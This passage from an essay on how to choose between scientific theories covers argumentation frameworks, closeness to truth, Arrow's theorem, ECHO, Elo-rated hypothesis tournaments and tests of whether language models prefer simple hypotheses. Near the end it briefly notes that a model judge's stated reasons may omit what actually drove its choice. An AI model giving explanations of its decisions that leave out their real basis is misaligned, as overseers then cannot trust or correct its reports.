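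If the criticisms never ended, with each argument attacked by the next, the loop would accept nothing, since the grounded extension is empty whenever every argument has an attacker. In other infinite debates, an argument can have infinitely many attackers, with one removed in the first round, another in the second, and so on. Some attackers remain after any finite number of rounds, so the argument becomes acceptable only after infinitely many. Andrews and San Mauro prove that no program can decide in general which arguments are in the grounded extension of an infinite debate, even when a program can list all the attacks. This has some practical importance for systems that build arguments from rules, because a few rules can generate infinitely many arguments, but a debate between people about the seasons is finite.

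### Several survivors

When two good explanations survive, Deutsch recommends a crucial test, ideally one in which every possible result makes all but one of them problematic. Temple says we may use any survivor, or set a more demanding purpose that only one can meet. Dung also defines the preferred extension, a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack each other and can answer every outside attack. Without the logbooks there are two such sets, one containing Doubt and Myth and the other containing Doubt and Tilt. Each is a position someone could consistently defend, but the definition gives no way to choose between them.

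According to *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), Dung proved that if the attacks never run in a circle, there is only one preferred extension, and it is identical to the grounded one. Criticisms and replies usually don't run in a circle, but two rivals that attack each other always do, so reaching a verdict between them takes a criticism from outside the pair.

Rivals are also very easy to add. Once we list the theory that the Earth's axis will swing upright next New Year's Eve, it blocks the tilt theory until someone criticises it, and another version can name a different date. Temple advises making criticisms broad enough to cover whole classes of ideas. For example, the criticism that nothing explains why the axis should swing defeats the theory for every date.

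Miller raises a harder case, in which one course of action has survived serious criticism and others have escaped it only because nobody has examined them. Common sense favours the examined one, but the loop treats them alike because it records only whether attacks succeeded or failed, not how hard anyone tried. Miller describes this choice as perhaps the most difficult question for this philosophy. It is close to the old difficulty about acting on the best-tested theory.

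### When every theory has failed

Sometimes criticism defeats every candidate explanation. Temple would then look for new ideas, choose an easier purpose or give up. Deutsch would go on using a problematic theory that has no good rival. Even when several theories are all known to be false, we may want to prefer one of them. Popper's corroboration score can't rank them, because it gives every refuted theory −1.

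Popper proposed in 1963 that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. He defined theory B as closer than theory A if B implies every truth that A implies, A implies every falsehood that B implies, and B implies at least one more truth or one fewer falsehood. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than any other theory.

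Suppose B is false, so that it implies some falsehood f:

- If B implies a truth t that A does not, then B also implies "f and t", which is false. A doesn't imply "f and t", because it would then imply t. So any truth added to a false theory brings a new falsehood with it.
- If A implies a falsehood g that B does not, then A also implies "f is false or g is true", which is true because f is false. B cannot imply this, because together with f it would give g. So any falsehood removed takes a truth with it.

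For example, let A be the claim that Australia and South Africa are both cold in January, and B the claim that Australia is. B avoids the falsehood that South Africa is cold, but it doesn't imply the truth "either Australia is not cold or South Africa is", which A does. If we instead add to B the truth that Greece is cold in January, the result implies a new falsehood, that Australia and Greece are both cold.

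Logicians have since proposed many other definitions of closeness to the truth. Miller defines it as one minus a theory's distance from the whole truth, using a measure of the distance between theories. He admits there is "a long long way to go" before we properly understand how one hypothesis can be closer to the truth than another.

Miller also sketches a measure that could tell us more about a refuted theory. It is the content that the theory shares with the evidence, defined as one minus the probability that at least one of the two is true. Unlike Popper's score, it can be positive for a refuted theory, but it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Suppose the four combinations of cold and warm in Greece and Australia are equally probable, and we observe cold in Greece and warmth in Australia. A theory that predicted cold in both places scores 1/2, and so does a theory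 that predicted warmth in Greece and cold in Australia, although it was wrong about both. When the evidence contradicts a theory, the probability that at least one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities, so the score doesn't depend on how badly the theory failed.

Another possibility is to compare false theories only for a stated purpose, as Temple does with all ideas. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough to send a spacecraft to the Moon, but not to predict Mercury's orbit to within an arc-second per century. Miller similarly suggests that a hypothesis approximates the particular truth it was meant to capture, but worries that this mixes logical questions with practical ones. The worry seems justified, because an ancient Earth-centred model of the sky also works well enough for finding the planets with the naked eye.

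## Combining several criteria into one ranking

Most of the procedures described so far apply one principle at a time. But scientists care about several things, and the best theory by one standard is often not the best by another. In 1977 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that he thought all scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that this list does not settle their choices, because people can interpret the criteria differently and give them different weights.

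Kuhn's example was astronomy around 1600. Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory and Copernicus's Sun-centred one were about equally accurate, but only Ptolemy's agreed with the accepted physics. Copernicus's used less mathematics to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, although calculating a planet's position took as much work in either. An astronomer could reasonably choose either theory, depending on whether he cared more about consistency with accepted physics or simplicity. Kuhn concluded that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice". Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains that Kuhn meant there are too many algorithms, each weighting the criteria differently, and no good way to choose among them.

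### A vote that goes in a circle

We can try to avoid choosing weights by giving each criterion one vote. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, shows what can go wrong with three theories and three criteria:

| | Explanatory power | Support by data | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on explanatory power and simplicity. B beats theory C on explanatory power and support by data. C beats A on support by data and simplicity. Whichever theory we choose, another one beats it on two of the three criteria.

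Baumann gives a second example with only two criteria, in which the size of a difference matters. Theory D explains much more than E and is slightly more complicated, and E compares with F in the same way. If we ignore slight differences in complexity, D beats E and E beats F. But the slight differences add up, and F may be so much simpler than D that it beats D. This circle arises because we ignored the small differences. Ranking the theories by a total score, however calculated, could not produce a circle.

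Baumann accepts the circles and concludes that "is a better theory than" need not be transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. He adds that new evidence usually breaks such circles soon. That may be true for scientists, but a decision procedure has to give an answer even before the new evidence arrives. We could call the first circle a three-way tie, but then the comparison between B and C would depend on A, because B would have beaten C if A had been worst on every criterion.

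### Arrow's theorem for theories

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining voters' rankings has some such fault. Okasha applies the proof to theories by putting criteria in the place of voters. The rule takes a ranking of the theories by each criterion and returns one overall ranking, which may contain ties but no circles. Okasha argues that it should meet four conditions:

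- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer however each criterion ranks the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always gets its way, whatever the others show.

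No rule meets all four if there are three or more theories. With two criteria, accuracy and simplicity, the proof is short.

1. Suppose A is more accurate than B, and B is simpler than A. The rule has to rank them somehow, so suppose it puts A ahead or level. (If it puts B ahead, the same argument works with the two criteria exchanged.)
2. Suppose a third theory, C, is less accurate than both, simpler than A and less simple than B. B is better than C on both criteria, so it ranks higher. By independence, C makes no difference to the order of A and B. So A ranks above C, although C is simpler. By independence again, A must beat C whenever A is more accurate and C is simpler.
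3. Now suppose that B is the most accurate, then A, then C, and that C is the simplest, then B, then A. B is better than A on both criteria, and A beats C by the previous step. So B beats C, although C is simpler.

Repeating the argument with the theories in other positions shows that the more accurate theory ranks higher whenever the criteria disagree. This makes accuracy a dictator, which the fourth condition forbids.

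This conclusion differs from Kuhn's, since it leaves us with no acceptable algorithm instead of too many. Okasha considers it the more serious threat to the rationality of science.

One escape is to accept the dictator, by always preferring the more accurate theory and using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that this rule would reward overfitting. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two theories, so a majority vote among the criteria works in that case. But many scientific choices involve more than two. If two quantities are correlated, for example, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

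### Simplicity rankings that cannot change

In the second step of the proof, B is simpler than C, and in the third, C is simpler than B. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that this reversal makes no sense, because new data can change which of two theories is more accurate but not which is simpler. A rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it.

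Morreau uses a model called Toy Science, in which a theory is a set of possible worlds, to show how few combinations of rankings can occur. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two criteria could produce about 2.2 billion combinations. Morreau's example has only 511 possible sets of data and one simplicity ranking, so at most 511 combinations can occur. Some accuracy rankings are also impossible. Every straight line is a parabola with one coefficient set to zero, so the best straight line can never fit the data better than the best parabola.

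In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepts that simplicity rankings are fixed, but replies that Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings, so someone would have to show that an acceptable rule exists for this set. Okasha reports that the economist John Weymark did so for two criteria without ties. For three theories, one rule always puts the simplest first and ranks the other two by accuracy. With the simplicity ranking fixed, it meets Arrow's other three conditions, including that neither criterion is a dictator. But it is a bad rule, because the simplest theory comes first however poorly it fits the data.

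Morreau has a second result that excludes this rule. A rule is neutral if it treats alike all pairs of theories that the criteria rank in the same way, so that if accuracy outweighs simplicity for one such pair, it does so for all of them. The rule above isn't neutral, because simplicity decides some disagreements between the criteria and accuracy decides others. Morreau proves that if the available theories are varied enough, every neutral rule that meets the weak Pareto condition has a dictator. Toy Science contains a varied enough collection, with twelve theories and 52 sets of data. Morreau sees nothing unscientific in weighing simplicity differently in ecology and in physics, but expects similar choices within one field to follow the same rule.

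Morreau is right that Arrow's original theorem doesn't apply to simplicity, but combining criteria remains difficult for anyone who wants one rule for all theories. A ranking shows which of two theories is simpler but not how much simpler, and making a sensible trade-off requires knowing both.

### Exchange rates between criteria

The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem disappears if the inputs are measurements comparable between voters. For theories, Okasha gives the example of Bayes' theorem, which combines two criteria by adding the log prior and the log likelihood.

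Suppose theory X has a prior of 0.4 and theory Y a prior of 0.1, which gives X an advantage of 2 bits. If the evidence has a probability of 0.1 under X and 0.8 under Y, Y gains 3 bits and comes out ahead. If its probability under X is 0.4 instead, Y gains only 1 bit and X stays ahead. Each criterion ranks the two theories the same way in both cases, but the overall order changes, so a rule that uses only those rankings cannot produce both results.

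This escape assumes that we can put a number on each criterion and that a unit of one is worth a known amount of the other. Bayes' theorem meets the second condition for probabilities, since one bit of log prior is worth one bit of log likelihood, but it doesn't cover criteria that aren't probabilities. Stegenga (2015) asks where this leaves Kuhn's other criteria. If simplicity, scope and fruitfulness determine the prior, some rule must combine them into one number, and Arrow's conditions apply to that rule as well. Okasha replies, fairly, that he meant Bayes' theorem only to illustrate the escape, but Stegenga's point still matters for anyone building a procedure. Priors based on description length avoid the problem only by ignoring every criterion except length.

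Stegenga also doubts that the necessary measurements exist for most theories. We can count the adjustable parameters in a formula, but when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any to count. Okasha largely agrees that the escape works in some cases and not in others. He adds that the criteria don't need a common unit. If each has its own scale with a true zero, we can still compare percentages. If a theory has 10% less scope than its rival but 15% more accuracy, its scope multiplied by its accuracy is 3.5% higher (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), whatever the units.

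Even with good measurements, people can disagree about how to weigh fit against simplicity. The Akaike criterion, another of Okasha's examples, scores a theory by its best-fit log-likelihood minus its number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100. An adjustable bias improves the log-likelihood by 2.01 compared with a fair coin. The Akaike criterion subtracts 1 for the extra parameter, so the biased coin wins. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of 100, or 2.30, so the fair coin wins. Both rules have serious arguments behind them, so measurements that avoid Arrow's impossibility result still leave Kuhn's problem of how to weigh the criteria.

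Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes something between rankings and measurements. A scientist gives each theory a grade on each criterion, from "bad" to "excellent". A procedure called majority judgment then gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades on either side of the median. Boyer-Kassem imagines these grades from an astronomer around 1600:

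| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | good | good | fair |
| Copernicus | good | bad | very good |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a median grade of "good". The tie-break favours Ptolemy, whose other two grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double. Boyer-Kassem presents this reversal as a formal version of Kuhn's claim. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because grades contain more information than rankings. But the method assumes that "good" for simplicity is worth as much as "good" for accuracy, so the exchange rate between criteria is implicit in what the grades mean.

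### A network that settles

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard published a program, ECHO, that looks for the set of hypotheses that fits together best. Each hypothesis and piece of evidence is a node in a network, with an activation between −1 and 1. A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it helps to explain, and a negative link joins hypotheses that conflict. Each piece of evidence also has a positive link to a special node whose activation is always 1, so evidence has some credibility of its own. When several hypotheses are needed together to explain something, the program divides the link's weight among them to reward simplicity.

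The program updates all the activations repeatedly until they stop changing. For each node it multiplies the activations of the linked nodes by the weights of the links and adds up the results, which gives the node's net input. The new activation is

a × (1 − d) + net × (1 − a) if net is positive

a × (1 − d) + net × (a + 1) if net is negative

where a is the old activation and d is a small rate of decay. ECHO accepts hypotheses that end with a positive activation and rejects those that end with a negative one.

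Suppose we want to explain why Greece is cold in January and why the noon Sun is low. The tilt theory explains both facts, and the Persephone myth explains only the cold. With weights that Thagard used in later simulations (0.04 for explanation, −0.06 for conflict, and 0.05 each for evidence and decay), the tilt theory settles at an activation of 0.52 and the myth at −0.15. If we weaken the conflict weight to −0.01, they settle at 0.47 and 0.28. The order is the same, but ECHO now accepts both rivals.

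Thagard's best-known historical case was Antoine Lavoisier's argument that burning consumes oxygen, against the older theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Thagard entered eight pieces of evidence, six oxygen hypotheses and six phlogiston hypotheses into the network. The oxygen hypotheses explained seven pieces of evidence and the phlogiston hypotheses explained three, and the network accepted the oxygen hypotheses. However, Thagard took the evidence and hypotheses from Lavoisier's own writings, and a defender of phlogiston would have drawn up a different list.

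ECHO combines breadth, simplicity and conflict with other hypotheses without anyone ranking the theories first, but a person has to list what explains what. Its results also depend on how we divide a theory into sentences. If we write the tilt theory as two hypotheses, one that the axis is tilted and another that it keeps pointing the same way, each one's links to the evidence get half the weight.

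### Tournaments between hypotheses

The remaining option is to ask a judge which explanation is better overall, without stating weights for the criteria. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, does this with language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes it as using several agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. It ranks them in a tournament, where a model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one.

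The results go into an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the first is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After the comparison its rating becomes

R₁ + K × (S₁ − E₁)

S₁ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move the rating. The second hypothesis loses as many points as the first gains. If one hypothesis leads by 400 points, the judge is expected to prefer it ten times out of eleven.

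Google's researchers checked the ratings against a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right about 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings carry information about correctness, but weaker evidence about new hypotheses, because a model may recognise the right answer to an exam question without being able to tell which of two untested ideas is better. Laboratory tests also supported some of the system's suggestions, including existing drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells, but experts had helped to choose which suggestions to test.

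Elo ratings always produce a ranking, even when the judge's preferences form a circle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With all three starting at 1,200 and K at 32, comparing them once in that order leaves A at 1,198.5, B at 1,200.7 and C at 1,200.8. If the order is B against C, C against A, then A against B, A ranks first. So the ranking depends on the order of the comparisons, and the final ratings don't show the circle. The ratings also violate Arrow's independence condition, since a hypothesis can overtake another by beating a third.

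### Do language models prefer simpler hypotheses?

If we rely on a language model's judgement, it helps to know what it favours. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models produce the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations. Its questions describe imaginary categories, so the models can't answer from memory. For example, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all "dalpists", and all three are "rainy". The best hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy. Harder questions nest categories up to four levels deep and require the model to infer several missing facts at once.

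An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov also score the quality of an answer:

quality = average uses per hypothesis in the answer / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation

A hypothesis is used each time it appears in the proof of an observation. An answer that fails to explain every observation scores 0. "All dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs and scores 1. Restating the three observations as hypotheses uses each one only once, so that answer scores 1/3. Adding a hypothesis that no proof needs to "All dalpists are rainy" halves the average number of uses per hypothesis, so the score correctly penalises claims like the sun god's pleasure.

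However, the formula does not penalize an unnecessary step in the middle of an explanation. Suppose the answer is that all dalpists are "rompuses" and all rompuses are rainy. Both hypotheses appear in all three proofs, so the average is still 3 and the quality is still 1, although one hypothesis would have been enough. Only the test for strong correctness detects the extra step, and that test requires knowing the right answer in advance.

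Three human judges compared the candidate answers to 100 questions, and the score matched their majority choice 79% of the time. Choosing by length alone matched it 51% of the time. But the judges were instructed to pick the most concise hypothesis that explained the observations, so the agreement shows that the formula captures this instruction fairly well. It doesn't show that people prefer simplicity unprompted.

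With one missing fact and one level of categories, every model in the first tests scored above 80% on both kinds of correctness. With several missing facts, moving from one level to two reduced most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, every model explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but almost never with the simplest set of hypotheses. The models often added unnecessary hypotheses or repeated the observations. They also reversed relations, such as claiming that all mammals are cats, and invented categories that weren't in the question.

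A later version of the paper added results for OpenAI's o3 and its 2026 model GPT-5.4. Both did better than the older Llama 3 70B, and a prompt with a reasoning template helped further. On the easier questions the answers explained the observations almost every time, but they matched the simplest explanation less often, and the gap grew with the number of levels. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what the best systems can do now. Sun and Saparov also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their questions. This raised its strong accuracy by 11 points on questions with one level but by only 1.5 on those with four.

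In these tests, models invent explanations, whereas in a tournament they compare existing ones. A model that pads its own answers might still recognise the shorter of two explanations. But the results do show that explaining the data and choosing the simplest explanation are separate abilities, so a judge that is good at the first may not be good at the second.

### A ranking without a stated principle

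A language model used as a judge can compare explanations in ordinary language, even when nobody has a measure of their simplicity or a likelihood for them. It doesn't need a list of weights, and it can take account of considerations that nobody specified in advance. One example is whether a goddess in an explanation could be swapped for another, which no formula so far has handled well. Two people will get the same ranking from the same inputs if they use the same model, prompt and order of comparisons, and remove any randomness.

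But this repeatability doesn't remove the judgement that a decision procedure was meant to replace. The prompt may list novelty, correctness and testability as criteria, but it doesn't specify how much novelty makes up for a given loss of testability. The model applies some exchange rate each time it decides, and only its decisions record that rate. The rate may also change from one pair to the next, which is what Arrow's conditions and Morreau's neutrality were meant to expose. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal the rate, because the model generates those reasons too and may leave out whatever determined its choice.

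Ayonrinde and Jaburi define many virtues separately, including Kuhn's, and advise preferring the theory with more of them, all else being equal. Every criterion is explicit, but the resulting ordering is only partial, like Deutsch's, because it doesn't rank two theories when one is simpler and the other is more accurate.

We could recover part of a judge's principle by experiment. We would give it thousands of pairs of explanations that differ in one known respect, such as an idle clause, one goddess swapped for another or a slightly worse fit to the data, and estimate how much each difference affects its choices. If the estimates were stable, we could turn them into a scoring rule with explicit weights, which other people could criticise. If they changed with the explanations' wording or order, we would know that the judge was not applying one principle.
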